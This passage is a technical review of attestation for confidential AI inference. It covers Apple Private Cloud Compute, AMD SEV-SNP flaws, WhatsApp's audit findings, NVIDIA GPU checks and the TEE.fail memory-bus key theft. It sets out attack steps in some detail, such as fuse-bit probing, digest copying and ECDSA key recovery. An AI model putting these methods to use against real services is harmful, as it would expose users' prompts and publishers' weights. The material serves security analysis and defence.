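The remaining obstacle is verifying the link between source code and binaries. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that Apple has not released the full source code and that outsiders can't reproduce its builds. The binaries also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that help readers understand compiled code. A researcher can confirm that a downloaded binary matches the log, but must reverse-engineer it to check whether it behaves like the published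 source.

### Testing the service from the user's side

Dittmar and colleagues did this for the software on users' devices. They used a Mac mini with macOS 15.5, turned off one of its main security protections to observe Apple's programs, and recorded the messages between those programs while the Notes app summarised a text. They confirmed the same structure on a research iPhone with iOS 26.2. The devices did use PCC's protocol. Users had no setting that restricted Apple Intelligence to models on the device, and even summarising an email required PCC.

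The group next tested the tokens that show a device is entitled to use the service. Each device has a long-lived token, which it exchanges for batches of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds without seeing their contents, so it can't connect a later request to the user who obtained the token. The group altered tokens stored on the device and sent requests.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens from another Mac, including a mismatched pair | Accepted |
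| Expired one-time tokens | Refused |
| A used one-time token | Accepted between two and five times |
| A long-lived token containing only zeros | Refused |
| A long-lived token with its type, random number and signature set to zero | Accepted |

The mismatched pair should have failed, because Apple's documentation said the server verifies that the one-time token came from the long-lived one. The last result also contradicts the published source code, which checks the signature. The researchers conclude that the check exists but isn't active. A setting might have turned it off, in which case someone could read the correct source and still be wrong about the running service.

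None of these results exposed a prompt, and an attacker still needed a valid one-time token. A more direct privacy risk is that a random value stored with each one-time token links it to the long-lived token, so someone with all three could tell which requests belong together. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. After the group reported its findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

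The experiments don't show whether the log check works, because the group altered tokens, not attestation reports. To test it directly, a researcher could present the device with a server running unlogged software and check whether the device refuses to send the request.

The researchers also built a chat program to question PCC's model and ran standard knowledge tests between December 2025 and early March 2026. The model scored noticeably below Apple's published result when they used Apple's 2024 prompting method. The researchers suggest several possible causes, such as different test questions or settings, or a different model on the servers. Outsiders could check for a different model if Apple published the weights and logged their hash. Without that, the researchers repeated selected questions to see whether the model had changed, and got the same answers.

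### Who vouches for the chip

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised the main objection soon after Apple announced the service: attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple released software that copied users' prompts, the software would have to appear in the log, and researchers would eventually get the binaries. But Apple also runs the certificate authority that devices rely on to identify keys from real Secure Enclaves. Apple could certify a key held on an ordinary computer and use it to sign a report containing the measurements of a release that doesn't copy prompts. Devices would accept the report, and the log would show nothing unusual.

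Tinfoil can't do this without the chip maker's help or a stolen key, because AMD or Intel certifies the signing keys. With PCC, Apple controls the software, the chip, the certificates, the log and the program that checks them on the user's device.

Apple addresses this by involving more people in certifying a server and by making a small number of fake servers less useful. Before sealing a server at the factory, Apple lists the components, photographs them at high resolution and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate only after these checks.

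An attacker with one false server also can't easily choose whose requests to read. The relay hides each user's address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user. Only a few servers can read each request, so a single false one could read only a small share of the traffic. To read a particular person's prompts, an attacker would probably have to compromise much of the service, and more people would have a chance to notice that.

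The accounting firm EY (2026) examined the certification process for the year from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026. Apple's certificate authority is offline, and a server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate. The checking software also compares the server's measurements with the log. EY concluded that Apple's controls provided reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments.

The published version is a SOC 3 report, a short summary for readers who don't need the details of each test. It excludes users' devices and the physical security of sites run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, where Apple keeps some of its servers. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports each year. EY gives no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme or on the performance and integrity of its AI.

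These measures protect against a thief, a dishonest employee or a supplier who swaps a component. They provide less assurance against misconduct by Apple itself. Photographs can reveal an extra part on a circuit board, but not a weakness that Apple deliberately designed into the chip. EY's opinion is similarly limited because it concerns whether Apple followed its process. A user who fears that a government could compel Apple to cheat has to rely on the number of people who would need to cooperate or stay silent.

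### Servers outside Apple's data centres

Apple announced the move to Google Cloud on June 8, 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. ABI Research reports that only the most capable of Apple's new server models depends on outside data centres. That model is intended for complex reasoning and tasks that use other software. Apple may also be changing its own servers. In August, iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) showed a chassis for up to 32 boards with Apple chips, but Apple has not confirmed the images.

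On Google's servers, Apple depends on outside chip makers, which it had avoided before, but the companies that vouch for the hardware are now separate from the one that signs the software. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence from at least two security chips or processors made by independent companies. A report forged with a stolen Intel signing key, for example, would not be enough to pass this check on its own.

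Apple also requires the host's software to meet the same rules on transparency and privileged access as the guest's, rather than relying on the confidential VM alone. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose. Outsiders can therefore examine the host's code, whereas other confidential VM services ask users to treat the host as hostile. Apple keeps the keys that decrypt requests in a separate confidential VM with no outside inputs, and records all the hardware in an append-only ledger.

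Apple still approves the software and controls the checks on users' devices, so users still have to trust Apple under the new arrangement. In June, Apple wrote that the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview, and promised researchers access to live servers and an updated security guide later in the year. EY's report doesn't cover these servers, because its reporting period ended five weeks before Apple announced them.

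## AMD's security processor: what a report is worth when its firmware is broken

WhatsApp's servers and Tinfoil's routers use AMD chips, whose security processor both measures the guest and signs the report. A client can check the software above the processor by comparing hashes, but has no independent way to check the processor's own firmware. Anyone who controls that firmware can sign a report with any launch digest. AMD expects to find flaws in the firmware, so it ties the signing key to the patch level, which lets a client reject reports from firmware with known flaws.

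### From a fused secret to a signing key

AMD fuses a 256-bit secret into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives its signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from this secret and the patch level. In AMD's earlier SEV technology, each chip had one permanent key. A host could load old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key and forge reports for any later version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reverse-engineered the derivation on Milan, the EPYC 7003 series, which was the first to support SEV-SNP. The patch level there consists of three version numbers from 0 to 255. They belong to the security processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware (which measures guests and signs reports) and the microcode of the main processor cores. The chip's unchangeable Boot ROM computes a chain of hashes from the secret:

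`S_255 = secret`, and `S_v = H(S_(v+1))` for every lower version v

For a boot loader with version 20, the Boot ROM hashes the secret 235 times. It passes on only values derived from S_20 and below, then blocks access to the secret until the next restart. This boot loader can keep hashing to get the values for version 17, and AMD uses this to let an updated server issue reports for an earlier patch level. A version 17 boot loader can't get the values for version 20, because that would require reversing the hash function.

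The boot loader starts a second chain for the SEV firmware's version, and a third chain covers the microcode. The order of the chains determines how much an attacker gains:

| What the attacker controls | Signing keys within reach |
|---|---|
| SEV firmware | Its own patch level and lower ones |
| Boot loader | Any SEV firmware version, combined with this boot loader version or a lower one |
| The fused secret | Every patch level |

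After a boot loader flaw, AMD therefore has to raise the boot loader's own number. Raising only the SEV firmware's number would not lock the attacker out.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, correctly states that a stolen VCEK doesn't reveal the key for any other version. However, firmware that holds a value from the chain used to derive these keys can compute the keys for lower versions.

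AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies each VCEK. A client gets the VCEK's certificate from AMD's Key Distribution Service by giving the chip's ID and patch level, and the certificate states both. Firmware at version 17 can write "20" into a report, but the report's signature matches only a certificate for version 17 or lower.

### Malicious microcode under a genuine report

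Microcode determines how a processor core carries out instructions. Google researchers found that AMD's cores didn't properly check the signatures on microcode updates (CVE-2024-56161). An attacker with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode without physical access. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and warned that it could compromise a guest's confidentiality and integrity. It affects EPYC chips from the first Zen generation to the fifth.

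The attacker doesn't need to forge a report. The launch digest is correct, and the user rightly believes that the published inference server is running. The user also believes that the processor protects the prompt. That may be false, because the cores work on decrypted data and run the attacker's microcode.

AMD corrected the signature check in new microcode. For some chips, it also released new SEV firmware so that a report can show the fix. A Milan report should list SEV firmware version 24 or higher, and a report from Genoa, the next generation, should list 23 or higher. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, the Linux package supplies only the SEV firmware. The complete fix needs a BIOS update from the server's maker.

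### Fabricked: a false digest from AMD's own firmware

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes an attack by a host that controls the hypervisor and the physical server's boot firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as hostile. The attacker needs no physical access and never obtains the signing key. Instead, AMD's genuine firmware signs a digest the attacker has replaced.

The parts of an AMD processor exchange data through an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric. During start-up, the server's boot firmware sets some of the rules for routing memory requests, then sends the security processor a request to lock them. Malicious firmware can skip the lock request, and the security processor didn't check for the lock before it set up SEV-SNP.

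As part of that setup, the security processor fills in a table that records who may access each page of memory. Because the routing rules are still open, the host can divert these writes so that they never reach memory. The security processor continues as if the writes had succeeded, but the host's own version of the table stays in place. The host can then overwrite pages that should be off limits.

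One such page holds the guest's launch digest and its debugging flag. The security processor encrypts the page, but has no way to detect a changed value. Schlüter and colleagues used this in two ways:

- They started a genuine guest and a modified one, and copied the encrypted digest from the first to the second. The modified guest's report then contained the genuine digest. This worked every time.
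- They let a genuine guest pass attestation, then altered the encrypted block with the debugging flag. Each change has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, and they needed 1.97 tries on average, or 1.6 milliseconds. The host could then read and write all of the guest's memory.

A user who trusts the copied digest believes that the published inference server will receive the prompt, when the guest could be running a program that stores every prompt. With the debugging flag, the user is right about the software and about the flag at the time of the check, but the host gains access to the guest's memory afterwards.

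The researchers tested only a fifth-generation Zen chip, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. The description of the flaw in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the document lists fixes for the third and fourth generations too. Operators of older servers should rely on the list of fixes. AMD gives the flaw a severity score of 5.9, which assumes no loss of confidentiality. That seems too low for an attack that let the researchers decrypt a guest's memory.

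AMD attributes the flaw to a missing check for the lock, which new firmware can add. Schlüter and colleagues found a second cause, which is that the interconnect applies its device rules to the security processor's memory requests before its memory rules. Correcting that order might require new hardware. The researchers expect the lock to stop the attack as long as the security processor also rebuilds its map of memory after locking.

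### Taking the secret out of a Milan chip

AMD's versioned keys still help against Fabricked, because a vulnerable server can't get a certificate for the patched level. Shen and Qin attack the secret that all the keys come from. Their attacker has full control of the host's software and can rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware. Many servers allow the flash to be rewritten through a remote management controller, so attacking them requires no physical access.

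The researchers first ran their own code on the security processor. Milan's Boot ROM checks the signature on an encrypted firmware file, but doesn't check the decrypted code. Someone who can change the decryption key can therefore change the code without invalidating the signature. AMD's fourth and fifth generations also check a hash of the decrypted code, which closes this gap.

AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the boot loader's version number. A host could still load the old firmware, since the Boot ROM accepts it, but would get only the keys for the lowest patch level. Shen and Qin agree that this defence worked as long as the secret stayed in the chip.

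The secret is stored in fuses, which can change permanently from 0 to 1 but never back. Milan blocks software from reading these fuses after start-up, but not from writing to them. The researchers found two ways to exploit this:

- Milan has an undocumented feature that lets a hash stored in the fuses replace the hash of AMD's public key. The attacker can write the hash of their own key there and sign firmware with version 255. The top of the chain is the secret itself, so this firmware receives enough to derive every key.
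- The attacker can set one bit of the secret to 1 and restart the server. If the signing key changes, the bit was 0. If it stays the same, the bit was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the secret.

The second method leaves every bit at 1, so the chip loses its original secret. The attacker keeps a copy, and AMD's certificates remain valid for the keys derived from it.

With the secret, an attacker can use any computer to sign a report with any digest and any patch level, including one that AMD hasn't released yet. The user would believe that the prompt was going to the published inference server on a fully patched AMD chip, when it could be going to an ordinary machine with no memory encryption.

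AMD does not plan a fix. In its April 2026 reply, which Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD wrote that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) adds that the attack's first step is "not possible on modern firmware". But the host chooses the firmware and can reinstall the old version. AMD's 2021 defence limited old firmware to old keys for this reason, and the fuse attack removes that limit.

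Shen and Qin propose write protection for the fuses and changes to the Boot ROM, which could help future chips. A cautious client has to reject all existing Milan servers or accept only particular chips it has reason to trust. Shen and Qin don't establish whether the fuses are also writable in later generations.

### The patch level that WhatsApp believed

The damage from attacks like these depends on what the client checks, and four findings from the Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp concern those checks.

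In finding 8, the app enforced a minimum patch level but took the chip's level from the report. Hess and colleagues describe a Meta engineer who buys an AMD chip with an old boot loader and uses a published flaw to run malicious firmware on it. The firmware signs a report that contains the genuine WhatsApp digest, the engineer's own encryption key and the latest patch level. The signature matches AMD's certificate for the old level, but the app accepts the report because it never compares the certificate's patch level with the report's. Users' phones then encrypt their messages to the engineer's key.

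Meta fixed this by having the app read the version numbers in AMD's certificate, which the chip's firmware can't alter. The fix would not stop an attacker who has a Milan chip's secret, because they can use a genuine certificate with the newest version numbers.

### One stolen key for every connection

Finding 7 concerns a different key, the private TLS key that a guest uses for its encrypted connections. The report contained a hash of the matching public key but no random number from the phone, so it never expired. An attacker who extracted the TLS key from one guest once could present the old report to any number of phones, from a computer without AMD protection.

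This matters because many attacks are hard to repeat. A side channel may need millions of signatures, and tampering with memory can crash a server or attract attention. Hess and colleagues point out that an attacker could carry out such an attack once on a purchased machine running the genuine WhatsApp image, then take the key and report into Meta's network.

Servers now include a random number from the phone's TLS handshake in each report, and the phone checks for it. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the whole handshake instead. Otherwise, an attacker with the TLS key of a guest that is still running could reuse the phone's random number in a separate connection to that guest and get a matching report.

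Tinfoil's report contains no random number from the user, so a stolen TLS key could be more useful to an attacker than it would be if the report included one. A random number doesn't stop an attacker who has the chip's signing key, because they can sign a new report for every connection.

### Any AMD chip in the world

WhatsApp accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, whether or not Meta owned it (finding 10). Researchers had already extracted signing keys from some chips by disturbing their power supply, and the keys were freely available online. AMD still issued certificates for those chips, each valid for seven years. A Meta engineer could have downloaded one of the keys and impersonated a WhatsApp server without attacking any hardware.

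Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta issue its own certificates to approved servers, or put a list of approved chips in the app. The app would have to take the chip's ID from AMD's certificate, since compromised firmware can write any ID into the report. They also advised Meta to use Genoa or later chips, because nobody had published a similar power attack on those chips.

AMD offers cloud companies a signing key, the VLEK, that they can load onto their chips and use instead of each chip's own key. The auditors advised against using it because, if one compromised chip leaked the VLEK, the thief could sign false reports, and checking them against a record of individual chips would not expose them.

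Meta has partly resolved the finding. It records each server's hardware identity when the server first joins and later checks for unexpected changes. It also publishes a hash of each server's VCEK certificate in a log at Cloudflare. Outsiders can search the log for keys known to be stolen, but can't confirm that a listed chip is in Meta's data centre or that nobody tampered with it before it joined. Meta says a future design will provide cryptographic proof of each host's identity.

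The auditors also recommended locked enclosures and tamper-evident seals. These help against an attacker who has to open the server, for example to read the memory bus. They would not reveal an attack on a Milan chip's fuses, which an insider could carry out through the remote management controller.

### Launch options that the app didn't check

Hess and colleagues reported in finding 9 that WhatsApp's app checked the debugging flag in the guest's launch policy but ignored several other options. They rated the finding informational because the missing checks make other attacks easier but don't expose messages by themselves.

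| Protection | What it guards against | Status after the fix review |
|---|---|---|
| No debugging | The host decrypting the guest's memory | Enforced |
| No migration agent | Another program moving the guest to a different machine | Enforced |
| No simultaneous multithreading | Spying between programs that share a core | Enforced through a platform setting |
| Ciphertext hiding | The host spotting repeated patterns in encrypted memory | Not enforced |
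| No power readings | The host inferring secrets from power use | Not enforced |
| 256-bit memory encryption | The use of weaker encryption | Not enforced |
| No CXL devices | Attached memory hardware that could replay old data | Not enforced |
| Single processor socket | Side channels between two processors | Not enforced |

Meta said that its kernel didn't support the remaining options and that it was working with vendors to add them. The auditors also advised checking a field that shows whether the processor has tested for memory aliases, where two addresses lead to the same physical memory. An attacker can use an alias to bypass the protection of a guest's pages.

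### Which check stops which attack

The fixes cover different attacks, so a client needs several of them.

| Attack | Random number in the report | Minimum patch level, from AMD's certificate | List of approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a report with a stolen TLS key | Stops it in most cases | No help if the chip was up to date | Stops it if the chip isn't listed |
| Old firmware that lies about its version | No help | Stops it | Stops it if the chip isn't listed |
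| Malicious microcode or Fabricked | No help | Stops it once the minimum includes the fix | Stops it if the chip isn't listed |
| A secret extracted from a Milan chip | No help | No help | Stops it if the chip isn't listed |

Of these checks, only a list of approved chips works against an extracted secret. The list fails if the operator's own staff attack a listed chip, and Meta's promise is meant to hold against such insiders.

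### What AMD considers in scope

Meta notes that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes side channels such as Prime and Probe, in which the host learns about a guest by watching a shared cache. AMD also excludes physical attacks, though it sometimes patches them. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD, August 2026) describes an attack that runs code on the security processor. The attack requires physical access and "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", but AMD released fixes for three generations of chips.

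AMD's response to the fuse attack is harder to reconcile with that position. Shen and Qin's attack needs only software access, which the threat model is supposed to cover, yet AMD saw no need to act. The reason it gave was that the attack builds on an older flaw, though it may also have no practical way to fix chips already in use.

The August fix can also be hard to verify. AMD marks it with a flag in the report, and the Milan package doesn't change the boot loader's version number. If the flaw gives an attacker control of the boot loader, an unpatched Milan server could derive the keys for the patched level and set the flag itself. A client that relied on the flag would repeat the mistake in finding 8.

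### How fast the minimum rises

A host can go back to old processor firmware, just as it can boot an old guest image. Suppose an operator updates an EPYC 9005 server to SEV firmware version 5, which blocks the Fabricked attack. A dishonest employee can restart the server with version 4 and carry it out. AMD's certificate will correctly list version 4, and a client whose minimum is 4 will accept it. The patch protects the user only after the client raises its minimum to 5.

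Clients usually learn about a flaw long after AMD does. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025) gives the date AMD received Google's report. The other dates come from AMD and the researchers.

| Flaw | AMD informed | Fixes for EPYC servers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode signatures | September 25, 2024 | December 13–16, 2024; planned for April 2025 on the 9005 series | February 3, 2025 |
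| Fabricked | August 3, 2025 | November 26 – December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 |
| Milan fuses | April 8, 2026 | None | May 2026 |

The delay gives operators time to install fixes before attackers learn the details, but in confidential computing the operator is a possible attacker. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge the problem that cloud providers, who have to deploy the patch, must hear about a flaw before their customers do. With Fabricked, about four months passed between the last fix in the table and publication. During that time, a client that knew the new version number could have raised its minimum without knowing the reason.

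If operators haven't yet installed a new firmware version when the client starts requiring it, the client rejects uncompromised servers and the service may fail. AMD sends fixes to hardware makers, which prepare BIOS updates for their own servers, and operators then have to install the updates and restart the servers. WhatsApp sets its minimum version in the app's source code, so raising it takes an app update, and phones that haven't installed the update keep the old minimum.

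Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta patch AMD firmware flaws as soon as they become public, in a way that outsiders can later confirm from the transparency logs. For some flaws, AMD doesn't give clients a version number they can require. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) presents another attack that misdirects the security processor's memory requests. AMD's bulletin (2026) lists two related flaws, one of which could let an attacker run code on the security processor. In September 2026, AMD removed the patch-level values for attestation from the bulletin.

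The fixes came in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fix, so the minimum version for Fabricked may be a useful substitute. Meeting that minimum doesn't prove the other fixes are installed, because an operator can load newer SEV firmware into a running server without installing the rest of the package.

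## GPU firmware checks and the physical theft of attestation keys

AMD's report covers the processor and the guest but not the GPUs, where most of a large language model's computation runs. The guest has to send the weights and prompts to the GPUs over connections that the host controls. If the guest accepts whatever device the host attaches, prompts can leak even though every earlier check passed. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode keeps the host out of the GPU's memory and lets the guest request a signed report on the GPU's firmware. It works only with a confidential VM.

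### How a guest checks an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest from patents, NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and tests on an H100 in an AMD server. The check works as follows:

1. The GPU starts from unchangeable code in the chip. Each stage verifies NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it.
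2. The GPU derives a signing key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A permanent device key, unique to that GPU, certifies the signing key.
3. The GPU and the driver in the guest agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt data between them.
4. A verifier program in the guest follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.
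5. The verifier requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurement records, and checks the signature.
6. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares the measurements.
7. If everything matches, the guest can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

The signatures in step 1 keep altered firmware from running, but any version NVIDIA has signed will pass. Step 6 has a similar gap because old firmware matches the list for its own version. A careful verifier therefore also has to restrict which versions it accepts.

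The guest usually runs this check while booting, as Tinfoil's does, so the user can trust the result only through the guest's own measurement.

Once the GPU is ready, the guest encrypts data and places it in a buffer that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its memory. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. They found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not most of the information about the command queue. A host could change that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source.

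Researchers tested how much of the GPU's control interface the host can still see. Their program read about 4.2 million addresses. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a nonzero value. These may be harmless settings for managing the GPU, but NVIDIA doesn't document them, so outsiders can't tell.

### A GPU that nobody had verified

In the audited version of WhatsApp Private Processing, the guest virtual machines turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked its attestation evidence. Hess and colleagues describe in finding 28 how a Meta engineer could have exploited this by attaching a device that imitates an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The device would record everything it received and pass the work to a real GPU with confidential mode off, so the answers would look normal.

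The encrypted channel doesn't help, because the guest's driver would agree on the keys with the impostor. The launch digest is also correct, since the guest's software is genuine. The impostor has no key certified by NVIDIA, but the guest never checked for one. The auditors rated the finding high in severity and medium in difficulty.

Meta fixed it before launch, and the guest now checks the GPUs and the switches that connect them before it starts the main service. At first, Meta built NVIDIA's expected values into the guest image. According to its October 2026 white paper, Meta now downloads them in advance and the host passes them to the guest during boot. This is safe only if the guest verifies NVIDIA's signature on the values, because a hostile host could otherwise supply ones that match bad firmware.

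Meta also hard-codes the permitted versions of the GPU's start-up firmware and the switches' firmware. This closes the gap in step 6, because a host can't install old firmware and supply the matching old list. But Meta has to release a new guest image before it can deploy a firmware version that isn't already permitted.

A correct check still leaves two physical weaknesses on Hopper, both of which Meta acknowledges. The GPU's memory isn't encrypted, so someone who could tap it might read weights and prompts. To prevent this, Meta relies on the chip's packaging, the memory's speed and a lock that applies when the GPU resets. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, isn't encrypted either. Meta points to its speed and to the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting it. Even if no such equipment is sold today, that is a weak defence for a service that expects attacks from well-funded insiders.

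### What an outside team could verify on Google Cloud

A customer of a large cloud company has even less access to the hardware than Meta does. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, tests what such a customer can check on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs.

Intel offered a service that was meant to check the CPU and GPU together, but it didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS combined the two checks itself. Its client first verified the TDX report, which contained a random number from the client and a hash of the guest's TLS certificate. The client then connected to the guest with that certificate. The guest checked the GPU and returned a signed verdict from NVIDIA's online attestation service. The guest also chose the random number for the GPU's report, so the client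 relied on the guest's software to ensure that the GPU evidence was fresh.

Both checks generally worked, but CENSUS could trace only some of the evidence to its source.

| Component | What CENSUS could check | What it had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel image | It predicted the value in RTMR1 exactly | Nothing further for this register |
| Boot firmware | It reproduced the value in MRTD with a Google tool | Google doesn't publish the source code |
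| Quoting Enclave | It rebuilt the program and got Intel's hash | Nothing further for this program |
| TDX module | It read the module's hash in the report | Nobody outside Intel had a documented way to rebuild it |
| The machine's certification key | It followed the certificates to Intel's root | Intel could derive the private key and sign a false report |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's service accepted the measurements | The firmware is closed, and NVIDIA supplies the expected values |

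CENSUS also points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware and then interfere with the encrypted channel. The guest therefore has to protect the driver with its own boot chain, for example by storing the driver on a disk that dm-verity checks.

Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot so that the guest loads only signed GPU drivers. As with kernels, the signature doesn't show which approved version is running. Google also warns of a fault that can make a GPU's measurement record at index 9 fail to match its expected value. The workaround is to stop the guest fully and start it again. Until someone does that, a guest that fails closed won't serve users. If the operator sets the guest to ignore record 9 instead, the guest won't detect a real change to whatever that record measures.

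CENSUS considered it unlikely that Intel would sign a false report and wrote that only Intel could access the private half of the machine's certification key. Six months later, researchers announced that they had recovered such a key from a running server.

### Recovering Intel's key from the memory bus

Intel's software signs TDX reports in two stages. The Quoting Enclave signs the report, and a second Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, uses the machine's certification key to certify the Quoting Enclave's key. Both programs run on the main processor and use the server's ordinary memory, which the processor encrypts.

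In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked this encryption with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and the server so that an instrument can record the traffic. They built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Their interposer was the first for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

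The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. It always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes, as Linux's default disk encryption does.

1. The attacker fits the interposer to one memory module and boots the server with a modified host operating system.
2. The operating system places the certification program's memory on the watched module. It also pauses the program and clears the processor's cache at chosen moments, so that the data has to cross the memory bus.
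3. The attacker has the program produce a signature. For each signature, the program picks a secret random number, k, and uses it a few bits at a time to look up entries in a table.
4. The attacker builds a dictionary of the table's encrypted entries and matches them with the encrypted values that the program uses. Each match reveals a few bits of k.
5. With the whole of k, the attacker calculates the private key.

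The last step follows from the formula for ECDSA, the signature method. A signature on a message hash z consists of two public numbers, r and s:

`s = (z + r × d) / k (mod n)`

Here d is the private key, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Dividing by k means multiplying by the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula:

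`d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)`

Suppose n is 97, the private key d is 23, k is 45, z is 30 and r is 12. (In real signatures, r depends on k.) Then z + r × d is 306, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 97. Modulo 97, dividing by 45 is the same as multiplying by 69, so s is 65. As in the real attack, an attacker who knows k needs only this one signature to recover d. The attacker computes 65 × 45 − 30 = 2,895, which leaves a remainder of 82. Dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 89, and 82 × 89 leaves a remainder of 23, which is d.

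### Using another computer's GPU as evidence

An attacker who has the certification key can certify their own signing key and use it on any computer to sign TDX reports containing any measurements. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", meaning fully patched, so requiring a minimum patch level doesn't stop the attack.

Researchers used forged reports to run two dstack applications without any hardware protection, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation because the researchers presented evidence from a GPU in a different computer.

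The attack didn't require breaking NVIDIA's chip, because the GPU's report is genuine but doesn't show which guest the GPU serves. Normally, the measured software in the guest provides that link by checking the GPU it is about to use. If an attacker can forge the guest's measurements, the link can't be trusted. Adding a random number from the user may not help, since the attacker can forward it to the distant GPU and return the signed answer.

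A user who relied on this evidence could be sending prompts to an ordinary computer whose operator can read them. A model publisher's weights could be exposed the same way, because a key service that accepts the forged report would release the decryption key.

The attacker has to open a server and control its host software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which provide 16 channels. The interposer monitors only one, so the operating system has to move the target's memory onto that channel. Each stolen key belongs to one machine, so a verifier that learns of the theft can reject that machine.

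The result on AMD is narrower, because Chuang and colleagues don't report recovering the key that AMD's security processor uses to sign attestation reports. They did recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a guest virtual machine. Their test used a fifth-generation Zen processor with ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host's software from reading the encrypted memory but doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from doing so.

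An attacker with a guest's own key could still impersonate that guest to its users. WhatsApp's guests also use elliptic-curve keys for their connections, but they create a new key for each connection request and tie the attestation report to a random number from the phone. A key stolen from one of them would be much less useful than one stolen from a server that keeps the same key until it restarts.

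### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both responded on October 28, 2025. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. In it, Intel repeats its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

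The companies had already ruled these attacks out of scope, and they expect data centres to guard their servers. Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use confidential computing so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the server. The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents virtual machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers or remote intruders. It is a serious problem for WhatsApp, because Meta promises protection from its own staff, some of whom can reach the servers. It is worse for a publisher whose model weights run in a customer's building.

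The dispute is sharpest for networks that let anyone contribute a server. *WireTap*, a related attack on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory, also cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, quotes the WireTap paper's advice not to let "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes. It presents this as an argument against open networks altogether. That conclusion seems right if a valid attestation report is the only requirement for joining.

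The most obvious way for operators to prevent physical key theft is to lock their sites. Beyond locks and seals, Hess and colleagues advise Meta to keep each server's identity key only in memory and to fit a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the case. Opening the server would then erase the key, and Meta would have to investigate before readmitting the server.

Locking up servers doesn't stop an attacker from buying the same type of server and extracting its key at home. Clients therefore also need a list of authorised machines, and WhatsApp has only a partial list. Chuang and colleagues recommend either such a list or proof of a machine's location, and say that several blockchain services are adding both. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls proof of location "data center execution assurance".

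Even together, lists and locks don't fully protect users from an operator that controls both. Apple reduces this risk by requiring evidence from two independent chips on Google's servers.

### What has changed on current hardware

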